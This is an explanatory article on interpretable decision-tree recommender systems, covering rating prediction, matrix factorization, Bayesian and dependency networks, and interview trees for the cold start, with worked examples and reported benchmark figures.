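# Decision-tree recommenders that can be read: what they reveal about their own behaviour, and what readability costs

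## Rating prediction, decision trees and what it means to read a model

A recommender system predicts how much people will like things they have not yet tried, such as films, television programmes or jokes, and uses the predictions to choose what to show them. Collaborative filtering makes these predictions from the recorded preferences of many people, without needing descriptions of the items. Its most accurate models store what they have learned as long lists of numbers that mean little to a human reader. Since 1998, a smaller line of work has built collaborative filters from decision trees instead. A decision tree puts each case through a sequence of tests, such as "is the film a comedy?", until it reaches an end point, or leaf, that holds a prediction. A person can trace the route on paper. Researchers can measure how much accuracy this approach loses and how much it helps the reader.

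### The rating table

The data form a table with a row for every user, a column for every item, and a rating wherever a user has rated an item. Most cells are empty, and collaborative filtering is the task of filling them in. Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released such a table in 2006 for a public prediction contest. It covers over 480,000 users and 17,770 films. Koren and Bell report in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering* that the average user rated 208 films, which leaves about 99% of the cells empty.

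Missing ratings are not random. Breese, Heckerman and Kadie (1998), in *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering*, observed that people vote on items they have accessed, and are more likely to access items they like. Which items a person rated is therefore informative, whatever the scores. Koren and Bell report a significant gain in accuracy on the Netflix data from using this information.

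Much of a rating has nothing to do with the match between a person and an item. Some users mark everything high, and some films please nearly everybody. The baseline prediction captures these two tendencies and nothing else:

$$b_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all ratings, $b_u$ is the user's bias (how far $u$ tends to rate above or below the mean) and $b_i$ is the item's bias. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives an example in which the overall mean is 3.7 stars, the film *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and Joe, a critical viewer, tends to rate 0.3 below average. The baseline for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is then 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

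A film with only a few ratings can look far better or worse than it is, so estimates of its bias need to be pulled toward zero. One simple method adds up the differences between the film's ratings and the mean, then divides by the number of ratings plus a constant. Koren and Bell give 25 as a typical value for the constant on the Netflix data. With that value, a film with 5 ratings, each one star above the mean, gets a bias of 5/30, or about 0.17. With 500 such ratings, the bias is 500/525, or about 0.95.

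### Matrix factorization

The baseline puts the films in the same order for every user, because a user's bias raises or lowers all of that user's predictions together. Matrix factorization adds personal taste. It gives each item a vector $q_i$ and each user a vector $p_u$ of the same length, and adds their inner product to the baseline:

$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + q_i^\top p_u$$

Each coordinate of these vectors is a latent factor, which the training procedure learns from the ratings without anyone giving it a meaning in advance. Suppose there are two factors, that *Titanic* has the vector (1.2, −0.5) and that Joe has (−0.5, 0.4). The inner product is 1.2 × (−0.5) + (−0.5) × 0.4 = −0.8, so Joe's predicted rating drops from 3.9 stars to 3.1.

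A common way to learn the vectors is to go through the known ratings one at a time, compare each with the current prediction, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. A penalty on large values discourages the model from memorising its training data. If Joe actually gave *Titanic* 4 stars, the error is 0.9, and with the settings Koren and Bell used for Netflix, the first number in the film's vector would move from 1.2 to about 1.198. Training repeats these steps over many passes through millions of ratings. SVD++, a refinement often used for comparison, adds to each user's vector a learned contribution from every item the user has rated, regardless of the score.

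Latent factors can sometimes be interpreted. When Koren and colleagues plotted Netflix films on the first two factors, one axis ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama and comedy with strong female leads, and the other from mainstream formula films to quirky independent ones. But people who already knew the films added these labels afterwards. The plot also placed *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* side by side, and separating them required a third factor. Reading every factor is impractical in bigger systems, because the larger models in the same article have hundreds of factors and the team's prize-winning entries combined more than 100 sets of predictions.

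Matrix factorization can't personalize predictions for a user who has rated nothing. The penalty keeps the new user's bias and vector at zero, so the predicted rating for item $i$ is $\mu + b_i$, the same for every new user. Similarly, a user gets the same prediction for every new film. Having few or no ratings from a user or for an item is called the cold start. Systems that use item descriptions handle new films better, because a film's genre is known before anyone has rated it.

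### Measuring error

To test rating predictions, researchers usually hide some of the known ratings, predict them, and compare the predictions with the actual ratings. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors weigh more. If three hidden ratings are 4, 2 and 5 stars and the predictions are 3.5, 3 and 3, the errors are 0.5, 1 and 2 stars. The MAE is 3.5/3, or about 1.17 stars. The squared errors are 0.25, 1 and 4, with a mean of 1.75, so the RMSE is about 1.32 stars. The two-star error accounts for 57% of the sum of the errors and 76% of the sum of their squares. Breese and colleagues used a variant of MAE that averages within each user first and then across users, so that someone with three hidden ratings counts as much as someone with three hundred.

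The useful range of RMSE is narrow. On the Netflix data, predicting the overall average every time gives an RMSE of 1.1296, predicting the user's own average gives 1.0651, and predicting the film's average gives 1.0533 (Leskovec, 2015, *Mining Massive Datasets*). Netflix's in-house system reached 0.9514. The contest's grand prize required a 10% improvement, to 0.8563, which took the winners almost three years. A difference of a few hundredths between two methods is therefore worth attention, and Koren and Bell cite evidence that small gains in RMSE can noticeably change the quality of the top few recommendations.

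Most of the evidence on tree-based recommenders and competing methods comes from six datasets. Three of them come from MovieLens, a film recommender run by the GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota. Figures from different datasets cannot be compared directly because the rating scales differ.

- EachMovie has 2,811,983 ratings of 1,628 films by 72,916 people, by the count in GroupLens' *EachMovie*; votes run from 0 to 5 and date from 1995 to 1997, and HP withdrew the data in 2004.
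- Netflix has over 100 million ratings in whole stars from 1 to 5, which customers gave between November 1999 and December 2005.
- MovieLens 100K has 100,000 ratings from 1 to 5 by 943 users on 1,682 films, from 1997 and 1998, with genre labels for each film.
- MovieLens 1M, which GroupLens released in 2003, has 1,000,209 ratings by 6,040 users on 3,706 films, with 95.5% of the cells empty, according to RecSysWiki's *MovieLens 1M Details*.
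- MovieLens 20M has 20,000,263 ratings in half-star steps by 138,493 users, in a collection of 27,278 films; GroupLens (2016) drew it from two decades of activity, 1995 to 2015.
- Jester has about 4.1 million ratings of 100 jokes by 73,421 users on a continuous scale from −10 to +10, in the version that kidzik (2011), in *Jester 1*, describes; other versions have more jokes.

An error of one point is a quarter of the rating range on MovieLens 100K but only a twentieth on Jester. The scores also depend on which users are included. MovieLens 100K and MovieLens 20M both leave out anyone with fewer than 20 ratings, and Shulman and Wolf (2019) applied the same minimum to Jester in *Meta Decision Trees for Explainable Recommendation Systems*. Scores on such data therefore cover only users who have already rated at least 20 items, and studying the cold start requires simulating it by hiding most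 of a user's ratings.

### Growing a tree

A regression tree is a decision tree that predicts a number. The algorithm starts with all the training cases in one group and tries every available test. For each test, it splits the group in two, predicts the mean of each part, and adds up the squared errors. It keeps the test with the lowest total, then repeats the search inside each part until the groups are too small or further tests reduce the error too little. The mean of each final group becomes the value at that leaf.

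Here are six invented ratings by one user:

| Film | Year | Comedy | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1979 | no | 4 |
| B | 1982 | yes | 5 |
| C | 1991 | no | 1 |
| D | 1995 | yes | 4 |
| E | 1996 | no | 2 |
| F | 1997 | yes | 2 |

The mean rating is 3, and the squared errors around it add up to 12. Splitting by genre gives the comedies a mean of 3.67 and the other films a mean of 2.33, which lowers the total to 9.33. Splitting at 1990 lowers it to 5.25. The two older films have a mean of 4.5 and a squared error of 0.5, and the four newer ones have a mean of 2.25 and a squared error of 4.75. No other split by year gets below 9. The 1990 split therefore goes at the top of the tree.

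Genre is the best test for the four newer films. The comedies average 3 and the others 1.5, so splitting by genre reduces the squared error in that branch from 4.75 to 2.5. If every leaf must hold at least two films, the tree stops growing there. The finished tree predicts 4.5 for any film from before 1990, 3 for a later comedy and 1.5 for any other later film. The algorithm chooses the best test at each step and does not revise it, so it can miss a better tree that starts with a weaker test.

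### Where the tree sits

The tree above belongs to one user, and its node features (the quantities it tests) are attributes of films. Designers have also used trees in other ways, and a node means something different in each.

Breese and colleagues grew one tree for every item, which predicts a person's vote on that item from their votes on other items. In their television data, the tree for *Melrose Place* tests whether a viewer watched *Friends* and *Beverly Hills, 90210*, and each leaf holds the probability that a viewer who reaches it also watched *Melrose Place*. With numerical votes, the prediction is the average of the possible votes, weighted by their probabilities. "No vote" counts as a value, so a node can also test whether a person voted on an item at all. The trees contain no information about the programmes themselves, so a reader has to work out what *Friends* and *Melrose Place*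 have in common.

A single tree can also serve the whole population. Its nodes test attributes of the item and, where the system has them, attributes of the user. If the tree tests only item attributes, it gives everyone the same prediction for a given film. Adding user attributes helps, but Shulman and Wolf judged the task too complex for one tree of this kind to be competitive. Interview trees also serve the whole population, but they are meant for the cold start, and their nodes test a new user's answers to questions such as whether they liked a particular film.

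When each user has a separate tree, its nodes test attributes of the items. For films, Shulman and Wolf used genre, release year, average rating and the number of ratings. The last two come from other people's ratings, so a tree that appears to concern one person also reflects the opinions of others. The design's weakness is that few users have rated enough items to grow a reliable tree. Shulman and Wolf's meta decision trees use neural networks trained on many users to generate a small tree for each user.

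Finally, the leaves can hold latent vectors instead of ratings. The nodes test a user's answers or an item's attributes, and the model computes the rating as an inner product, as in matrix factorization. A reader can see how the model sorted a person into a group, but the numbers in the vector are as hard to interpret as those in matrix factorization.

### Reading a model and learning about people

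A model is interpretable by design if a person can read the procedure that produces its predictions. The alternative is post-hoc explanation, in which a second method explains an opaque model's output after the fact. LIME, a well-known post-hoc method from 2016, fits a simple model to the opaque model's predictions for cases similar to the one being explained.

A post-hoc explanation can be plausible but have low fidelity, meaning that it doesn't closely match what the model computes. For recommenders, Shulman and Wolf also object that LIME builds a new explanation for each decision, so its explanations fail to capture the whole model that applies to a user. They cite research in which local explanations proved fragile under small changes to the input. A tree for one user avoids the need for separate explanations, because the same few tests apply to every film that user might see. Its fidelity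 is perfect as long as each film follows a single path, because the model computes its prediction by following that path. How the tests were chosen may still be obscure, as it is when a neural network generates them.

Perfect fidelity means the tree describes the model exactly, but people who read a recommender's tree usually want to know about the user. The invented tree above gives its highest prediction to films from before 1990. As a description of the user, this is a guess from six ratings, and it would fit several different people. One loves old films. Another doesn't care about a film's age but watches old films only when friends have praised them, so the old films in that person's record are a selection of the best. Both would produce the same six ratings and the same tree, but they would rate a mediocre film from 1975 differently. Even the year in the test is partly arbitrary, since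 any cut between 1982 and 1991 separates the six films in the same way.

More data from the same source makes the numerical estimates less uncertain, but it doesn't remove the selection, because people still choose what they rate. Accurate predictions on hidden ratings would not distinguish the two viewers either, since those ratings went through the same selection. To distinguish them, someone would have to ask the viewers or show them old films they had not chosen.

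## A tree for every item: television, web and film data, 1998 to 2000

The oldest of these designs gives each item its own tree. Breese and colleagues at Microsoft Research made the trees part of a Bayesian network, which combines a diagram of uncertain quantities, linked by arrows, with a set of probabilities. Each item is one quantity, and its values are the possible votes. An arrow from *Friends* to *Melrose Place* makes *Friends* a parent of *Melrose Place*, and the network stores the probability of each vote on *Melrose Place* for every combination of votes on its parents.

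A plain table of those probabilities grows very quickly as parents are added. A film with five parents, each with a vote from 0 to 5 or no vote, would need 7⁵ = 16,807 rows, most of them for combinations that nobody in the data has. A decision tree merges rows whose differences don't affect the prediction. The trees in the main experiments had about four to six parents and six to eight leaves each. Breese and colleagues also grew smaller trees, with two to four parents and four to six leaves, but the larger ones predicted better in every experiment. Even a larger tree fits easily on a page, but the whole model is harder to take in because it has a separate tree for each of the 203 television programmes.

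### The tree for *Melrose Place*

The *Melrose Place* tree comes from Nielsen's records of which network programmes people watched during two weeks in the summer of 1996. It has two yes-or-no tests, for *Friends* and *Beverly Hills, 90210*, and three leaves, so one branch of the top test leads straight to a prediction and only viewers on the other branch reach the second test.

Part of this tree is easy to explain, because *Melrose Place* began as a spin-off of *Beverly Hills, 90210*. The link to *Friends*, a comedy on a different network, is harder to explain. The three programmes may have shared a young audience, or people who watched a lot of evening television may have watched all three, and the tree could look the same in either case.

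### Sixteen comparisons

Breese and colleagues compared the tree networks with several other methods. The strongest rival was correlation, which works directly from the table of votes. To predict a person's vote on an item, it starts from that person's average vote and adjusts it according to how far other users' votes on the item are above or below their own averages. Users whose past votes correlate closely with the person's have more influence, and users with opposite tastes count negatively. Vector similarity is a related method that uses a different formula for each user's influence. Clustering sorts people into a few groups, three in the television data, and predicts from the habits of each group. As a baseline, the researchers recommended the most popular items to everyone.

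They used the Nielsen data, records of visits to 294 areas of Microsoft's website, and the EachMovie ratings. In the "all but 1" protocol, they hid one of each test user's votes and predicted it from the rest. In the other three protocols, they kept only 2, 5 or 10 votes and predicted the rest.

The researchers scored ranked lists of recommendations for all three datasets. An item the user chose counts fully in first place, half in fifth and a quarter in ninth, on the assumption that people are less likely to look at items further down a list. A perfect list scores 100. If a viewer's only hidden vote is for a programme that the method ranks fifth, the score for that viewer is 50. For EachMovie, the researchers also measured the average absolute error of the predicted votes. The three ranking comparisons and one error comparison, each under four protocols, make 16 combinations.

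The tree networks were best, or statistically tied for best, in 10 of the 16. So was correlation. Their scores on the Nielsen data show where each method had the advantage:

| Votes known | Tree network | Correlation | Most popular | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.90 | 39.44 | 20.17 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 42.24 | 43.23 | 19.53 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 47.39 | 43.47 | 19.04 | 2.42 |
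| All but one | 44.92 | 39.49 | 13.91 | 2.40 |

The rows have different test users and different numbers of hidden votes, so scores can be compared only within a row. With all but one vote known, the trees scored 5.4 points higher than correlation, more than twice the difference needed for significance. With two votes known, they scored 4.5 points lower. The bottom two rows show that a readable model need not be less accurate, at least compared with the methods of 1998.

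The trees also made recommendations faster than correlation on EachMovie, at 12.9 a second compared with 3.2. The compressed model took up 27 kilobytes, while correlation needed a 314-kilobyte database of votes. However, the trees took up to eight hours to learn and had to be retrained before they could reflect new behaviour.

### Why a few votes are not enough

The trees do badly with few votes because of the order of their tests. Suppose that the records of 1,000 viewers produce this invented tree for a programme T:

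| Route through the tree | Viewers | Watched T | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched A, watched B | 200 | 140 | 0.70 |
| Watched A, did not watch B | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Did not watch A, watched C | 100 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Did not watch A, did not watch C | 600 | 30 | 0.05 |

Suppose a new viewer has watched ten programmes, including A, B and T but not C. If the system has every vote except the one for T, the viewer follows the first route and the tree gives T a probability of 0.70. If the system has only the votes for B and another programme, D, the result is different. Breese and colleagues entered "no vote" for everything unknown, which in the television data is the same as "not watched", so the viewer goes down the branch for people who did not watch A. That branch has no test for B, and it gives T a probability of 0.05.

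The vote for B should have counted for a lot. Suppose that 50 of the 700 people who did not watch A watched B, and that 4 of those 50 watched T. Of all 250 people who watched B, 144 (58%) watched T. The tree ignores this evidence because it has no record of the vote for A. This would happen often, since if the system has two of the viewer's other nine votes at random, 28 of the 36 possible pairs leave out A. Correlation is less vulnerable because it has no fixed order of tests, so any known vote can help to find similar users.

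Trees can handle unknown votes better than this by taking a weighted average of the branches. Of the 250 people who watched B, 80% also watched A, so the average is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.576, which matches the 58% in the data. Breese and colleagues instead entered "no vote" in each tree independently. Another remedy is to ask the new viewer about A, as interview trees do. Without either remedy, a reader who follows the viewer's route will find the statement "did not watch A", which is false even though the model did use that route.

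The trees did much worse on EachMovie. With two votes known, they scored 28.64 for ranked lists, against 41.60 for correlation and 30.80 for listing the most popular films. A full model of about 1,600 films would have taken too long to learn, so Breese and colleagues trained the tree networks on the 300 most popular films and tested them on all the films. Five of the six combinations in which the trees were neither best nor tied come from EachMovie, so this shortcut may explain part of their poor record.

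Clustering is a fairer comparison because the researchers trained it on the same 300 films as the trees. With two votes known, clustering scored 38.06, more than nine points above the trees. With all but one known, the trees scored 23.49 and clustering 21.38. The missing films may explain some of the gap between the trees and correlation, but not why the trees scored so far below clustering when only two votes were known.

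### Dependency networks

A Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so if the tree for *Melrose Place* tests *Friends*, the tree for *Friends* cannot test *Melrose Place*. Someone who saw only the tree for *Friends* might wrongly conclude that *Melrose Place* doesn't help predict who watches *Friends*. Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues removed this restriction in *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization* (2013, first presented in 2000). To build a dependency network, their algorithm grows each item's tree independently and can use any other item as a test.

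Independent trees can be inconsistent with one another, meaning that no single set of joint probabilities would produce all of them. This matters little for recommendation, because each item's probability comes from one path through one tree. The system looks up the probability of every item the person has not yet chosen and ranks those items by probability.

The algorithm adds a test only if it makes the observed choices much more probable, averaging over all possible values of the probabilities at the leaves. For yes-or-no data, it has to make them more than 100 times as probable. Suppose 20 people reach a leaf and 10 of them watched the programme. A test that splits them into a group of 10 with 9 watchers and a group of 10 with 1 watcher makes the choices about 321 times as probable, so the algorithm adds it. If the groups have 8 watchers and 2 watchers, the factor is only about 16, and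 the algorithm doesn't add the test. With 40 people split in the same 8-to-2 proportions, the factor is about 546, which is enough. A link can therefore be missing simply because the data contain too few people.

Heckerman and colleagues tested the method on visits to Microsoft's website, stories read on the news site MSNBC, and the Nielsen data, in which five minutes of viewing counted as watching. They date the Nielsen records to 1995, a year earlier than Breese and colleagues do. When all but one of a viewer's choices were known, dependency networks scored 44.30 on the Nielsen data, against 45.55 for Bayesian networks and 13.59 for a list of the most popular programmes. Across all the tests, the dependency networks' advantage over the popularity list was on average about 4% smaller than the Bayesian networks' advantage. Heckerman and colleagues suggest that growing the trees independently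 wastes data, because a Bayesian network can infer some probabilities from others.

In return, dependency networks predicted faster, making 23.5 predictions a second on the website data compared with 3.9 for Bayesian networks. Learning the MSNBC model took 3.7 megabytes of memory, compared with 43 for the Bayesian network. The comparison did not include correlation, so it leaves open how either kind of tree model would have done against less readable methods on the new data.

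### Reading hundreds of trees

Heckerman and colleagues had the impression from practice that people without training misread Bayesian networks, though their paper reports no experiment with readers. Shown an arrow from X to Y, such people thought that X helps to predict Y but not the reverse, when in fact each helps to predict the other. In a dependency network, there is an arrow from X to Y if and only if the tree for Y tests X.

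The group's software, DNViewer, displayed the arrows as a map of the whole model. Double-clicking a variable opened its tree. A slider controlled how many arrows were visible, so an analyst could start with the strongest few and gradually add weaker ones.

To demonstrate the tool, Heckerman and colleagues used data from the research firm Media Metrix on the demographics and internet use of about 5,000 people in January 1997. Their aim was to explore the data, which contained no ratings, rather than to recommend anything. They noticed many links within the demographic variables and within the kinds of internet use, but few between the two groups. With the slider at its halfway point, the strongest link between demographics and internet use was between a person's sex and visits to pornographic pages. Each leaf of the tree for online shopping gave the probabilities of no visits, one visit and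 more than one visit a month.

The people reading the model here had built the tool, and even they warned that a statement that X helps to predict Y holds only in the context of the other variables in the network. Suppose that almost the same people watch programmes A and B, and that both audiences are likely to watch C. Once the tree for C has tested A, a test of B adds almost nothing, so the map has no arrow from B to C. If an analyst removed A from the data and grew the trees again, an arrow from B to C would probably appear, even though nobody's viewing had changed.

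One-way arrows are especially easy to overinterpret. Heckerman and colleagues call it interesting that sex is a significant predictor of socioeconomic status in the Media Metrix network, but not vice versa. The same remark appears with the direction reversed in *Data Visualization*, a section of the journal version of their article from the same year. One version may contain a slip, or the network may have changed between them. Either way, readers can learn little about people from the direction, because if sex carries information about socioeconomic status, then socioeconomic status also carries information about sex. The conference paper includes a theorem that every link runs both ways if the trees are consistent with one another and contain no unnecessary tests. A one-way arrow is therefore a sign that the algorithm grew the two variables' trees separately from limited data, and that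 only one tree gained a test on the other variable.

### From the laboratory to online shops

The method shipped in commercial products. Microsoft (1999) announced a plan to add the group's recommendation technology to Commerce Server, its software for online shops. Microsoft (2000) reported that its database software, SQL Server 2000, included dependency networks. Heckerman said that analysts, who had looked at one tree at a time, could now explore "hundreds of decision trees at once".

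Microsoft's manual page *Prediction and Data Mining* describes how Commerce Server used a collection of trees to recommend products while customers shopped. It gives the example of a rule that men over 55 who buy sports clothes are also likely to buy golf equipment. The research group's viewer also became part of the product, and Microsoft's *Prediction Model Viewer* page explains the same double click and slider.

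Microsoft's manual *Prediction Models* (2005) states that the tree models predict more accurately than memory-based methods, which include correlation. It does not mention that Microsoft's own researchers had found the reverse for television viewers with two known votes. Microsoft deprecated data mining, including the tree models, in SQL Server's analysis software in 2017 and discontinued it in the 2022 version.

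The commercial version had mixed results in an outside test. Demiriz, in *Enhancing Product Recommender Systems on Sparse Binary Data*, compared SQL Server's dependency networks with other recommenders for the telephone company Verizon. The test hid one of each customer's items and counted a success if that item appeared among the top five recommendations. On one set of Verizon customers, the trees succeeded 41.93% of the time, against 58.87% for the best setting of Demiriz's own method. On another set, the trees were slightly ahead, 47.59% to 46.20%. The most accurate method overall was a simple one that recommends items whose buyers overlap with the buyers of what the customer already has.

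On the data from Microsoft's website, the trees succeeded 31.07% of the time. They returned no recommendations for 41.47% of the test users, which Demiriz counted as failures. Among users who received recommendations, the success rate was about 53%. Every leaf holds a probability, so ranking all the items, as Heckerman and colleagues did, would have given everyone a list. The missing recommendations probably resulted from the way the product selected what to recommend. Test users had visited about four areas of the site on average, and the test hid one of them, so the trees typically had about three visits to use.

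## Trees that interview new users

When a customer had made only three visits, the item trees filled the gaps with "no vote". A recommender can instead ask for more information. Many services show new users a few films and ask for an opinion on each. Most newcomers know the biggest hits, but nearly everyone likes them, so the answers reveal little about taste. Divisive films would reveal more, but many newcomers haven't seen them. The most useful second question may also depend on the answer to the first, so an interview tree chooses each question based on the earlier answers.

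Most later designs start from the tree that Golbandi, Koren and Lempel (2011) proposed in *Adaptive bootstrapping of recommender systems using decision trees*. Each node holds one film, which the user answers with "like", "dislike" or "unknown", and each answer leads to a different branch with its own next film. In the example in their Yahoo patent, *Bootstrapping recommender system and method* (2013), the system first asks about *The Royal Tenenbaums*, then asks users who like it about *Armageddon*. After six or seven questions, the system recommends films that existing users with the same answers rated highly.

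Because "unknown" has its own branch, a route through this tree contains only the user's answers, never a false statement such as "did not watch A".

### Choosing the next question

The existing users never took the interview, so the algorithm works out their answers from their ratings. In the patent's example, where the average rating is 3.6 stars, four or five stars count as "like", one to three stars as "dislike", and no rating as "unknown".

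Each node $t$ represents the existing users whose answers lead to it. The node's prediction for a film $j$ is $\mu_t(j)$, the mean rating from the users at the node who rated that film. The squared error of the node adds up over all films:

$$e^2(t) = \sum_{j} \; \sum_{u \in S_t \cap R(j)} \left(r_{uj} - \mu_t(j)\right)^2$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of users at the node, $R(j)$ is the set of users who rated film $j$, and $r_{uj}$ is the rating that user $u$ gave it. To evaluate film $i$ as a question, the algorithm divides the users into those who like it, those who dislike it and those who don't know it, and adds up the errors of the three groups:

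$$\mathrm{Err}_t(i) = e^2(t_L) + e^2(t_D) + e^2(t_U)$$

The film with the lowest total becomes the question. A good question is therefore one whose answers help predict the ratings of many other films.

Testing every film this way would be slow if the algorithm had to go through all the users each time. Most of them have not rated the candidate film, so the "unknown" group is by far the largest, and Golbandi and colleagues avoid processing it. The squared error of a group's ratings of one film is $q - s^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of ratings, $s$ is their sum and $q$ is the sum of their squares. The algorithm calculates these three numbers for the whole node and for the users who like or dislike the candidate, then subtracts the like and dislike groups' numbers from the node's to get those for the "unknown" group.

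In this invented example, the candidate question is film A, and ten users at the node have rated another film, J:

| Group | Ratings of J | n | Sum | Sum of squares | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the node | all ten | 10 | 34 | 134 | 18.4 |
| Like A | 5, 4, 5 | 3 | 14 | 66 | 0.67 |
| Dislike A | 2, 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| A unknown | by subtraction | 5 | 17 | 63 | 5.2 |

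Asking about A would reduce the squared error for J from 18.4 to about 6.4. The algorithm adds up the errors for every film J, then does the same for every other candidate question.

Because of the subtraction, the algorithm has to process the average Netflix user's ratings at each level of the tree only for the 208 candidates that the user rated. Processing them for all 17,770 films would take about 85 times as much work.

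The tree stops growing when it reaches the chosen depth, when no question reduces the error, or when a node has too few ratings. The patent suggests a minimum of 200,000 ratings, which suits a dataset the size of Netflix's but would stop a tree built on MovieLens 100K before its first question. In *Exploiting Past Users' Interests and Predictions in an Active Learning Method*, Pozo, Chiky and colleagues (2018) pointed out that designers had not tested these trees on small datasets, where nodes quickly run out of ratings. Their version also uses predicted ratings to choose questions, and it achieved a lower error with fewer questions.

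### From a leaf to a list of films

Even in a large dataset, a leaf may contain only a few ratings of a particular film. Golbandi and colleagues therefore pull each prediction toward the prediction at the parent node $p$:

$$\hat r_t(j) = \frac{s_t(j) + 200\,\hat r_p(j)}{n_t(j) + 200}$$

Suppose the parent node predicts 3.5 stars for a film, and 50 users at the leaf give it an average of 4.5. The leaf's prediction is (50 × 4.5 + 200 × 3.5)/250 = 3.7 stars. If 2,000 users at the leaf gave it the same average, the prediction would be about 4.4.

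Predictions like these are cautious, and recommending the films with the highest predictions would give many people a similar list of widely liked films. The patent suggests subtracting 80% of each film's overall average before ranking. A film with a prediction of 4.4 at the leaf and an overall average of 4.3 then scores 4.4 − 3.44 = 0.96. A film with a prediction of 4.0 and an overall average of 3.2 scores 4.0 − 2.56 = 1.44, so it ranks higher despite its lower prediction. A reader who knows the route and the predictions also needs to know about this adjustment to understand the order of the list.

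The system can also use several trees at once and show one question from each on the same screen. To get a varied set, the algorithm grows 200 trees with some randomness in the choice of questions, then selects the few that work best together. On the patent's sample data, moving from one tree to five lowered the RMSE from 0.9725 to 0.9656. About 30 trees brought it to 0.9622, and adding more made almost no difference.

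Each tree's prediction gets a weight that depends on the user's answers along the route. A "like" counts 5, a "dislike" 1 and an "unknown" 0.02, and the algorithm squares the total. If a user likes one film and doesn't know the other five, the weight is 5.1² = 26. One "dislike" and five "unknowns" give 1.1² = 1.21, and six "unknowns" give 0.12² = 0.014. Golbandi and colleagues chose these values because they reduced the error, so they show roughly how useful each kind of answer was.

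### Answers that select a latent profile

Golbandi's leaves hold a separate average for every film, and many of those averages depend on few ratings. Later in 2011, Zhou, Yang and Zha replaced the averages with a latent vector in a method called functional matrix factorization. The tree supplies the vector that ordinary matrix factorization can't learn for a new user, as Navarro explains in *Functional Matrix Factorizations for Cold-Start Recommendation*:

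$$\hat r_{ij} = v_j^\top\, T(a_i)$$

The tree $T$ maps user $i$'s answers $a_i$ to a vector stored at a leaf, and film $j$ has the vector $v_j$. In Navarro's example, the first question is about *Lethal Weapon 4*. The second is about *Taxi Driver* for people who like it, *My Favorite Year* for people who dislike it, and *The Ice Storm* for people who don't know it. After two answers, each person has one of nine vectors. If that vector is (1.5, 0.5) and a film's vector is (2.0, 1.2), the predicted rating is their dot product, 3.0 + 0.6 = 3.6 stars. For a person with the vector (1.5, −0.5), the same film's predicted rating is 2.4 stars.

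The tree and the film vectors depend on each other, so the method fits them in turn. It starts with random film vectors. At each node, it tries every film as a question, divides the users into three groups by their answers, and calculates for each group the vector that best fits its ratings. It keeps the question with the lowest total squared error and continues down to a fixed depth. It then holds the tree fixed and recalculates every film's vector from the ratings and the leaf vectors. It grows the tree again with the new film vectors and keeps alternating until a stopping condition is met.

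A version with a single factor shows the arithmetic. Suppose film A currently has the number 2 and film B the number 1, and users in one group gave A ratings of 4 and 5 and B a rating of 3. The best number for the group is (2×4 + 2×5 + 1×3)/(4 + 4 + 1) = 2.33. Suppose another group has the number 1, and one of its users rated B 2. Ignoring the penalty on large values, the best new number for B is (2.33×3 + 1×2)/(2.33² + 1²), or about 1.40. The squared error for B's two ratings falls from 1.44 to 0.43.

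To test the method, Zhou and colleagues trained it on 75% of the users and treated the rest as newcomers. They used three quarters of each newcomer's ratings to simulate the interview answers and predicted the remaining quarter. Navarro gives these RMSEs for the MovieLens data:

| Number of questions | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional matrix factorization | 0.9509 | 0.9480 | 0.9437 | 0.9429 | 0.9410 |
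| Golbandi's tree | 0.9767 | 0.9683 | 0.9615 | 0.9512 | 0.9523 |
| Tree fitted to existing latent factors | 0.9913 | 0.9887 | 0.9789 | 0.9690 | 0.9557 |

Functional matrix factorization was about as accurate with three questions as Golbandi's tree was with six. Latent factors alone do not explain this advantage, because the method in the bottom row also used them and did poorly. It learned the factors by ordinary matrix factorization and then grew a tree to match them, so the factors never adapted to the differences between users that could be found in an interview.

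The questions are as easy to read as before, but the predictions are harder to interpret. In Golbandi's tree, a prediction of 4.4 for a film summarises what people with the same answers thought of it, whereas here it is an inner product of latent vectors.

### The films in the MovieLens tree

*Learning Multiple-Question Decision Trees for Cold-Start Recommendation* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2013) shows the first five levels of a ten-level interview tree for MovieLens 1M. The films in its questions include the disaster films *Armageddon* and *Dante's Peak*, the science-fiction films *Independence Day*, *Stargate* and *Demolition Man*, and the police film *Lethal Weapon*. They also include the offbeat comedies *Being John Malkovich* and *Rushmore* and the broader comedies *Austin Powers* and *Big Daddy*.

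The list resembles one of the axes that Koren and colleagues found in the Netflix data, which ran from mainstream formula films to quirky independent ones. The list, though, gives actual film titles, and readers can try the questions on friends. It contains films whose ratings help to predict the ratings of other films. A film that splits opinion for reasons unrelated to what people think of other films would make a poor question, and so would a very divisive film that hardly anyone has seen.

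The choice of any one film doesn't mean much, because several films are often almost equally good questions. Golbandi and colleagues added randomness to their trees by selecting each film with a probability proportional to the tenth power of the error it removed. A film that removes 95% as much error as the best one is chosen about 60% as often, so the system can give returning users a different interview.

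According to Sun and colleagues, the "unknown" branch often takes more than 80% of the users at a split, because most users have rated few of the films. In MovieLens 1M, about 96% of users would answer "unknown" to a question about the average film. Even a film that 1,200 of the 6,040 users had rated would leave 80% in that branch. Asking only about the most familiar films would shrink the branch, but the answers would be less informative.

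If 80% of the users at each question answer "unknown", a third of them reach the sixth question without having given a single opinion, and about a tenth finish all ten questions that way. The tree shows clearly that these users have not rated the films that divide the others, and their recommendations can only be close to the general averages. But "unknown" in these data means "not rated", so the group also includes people who saw *Armageddon* and never rated it.

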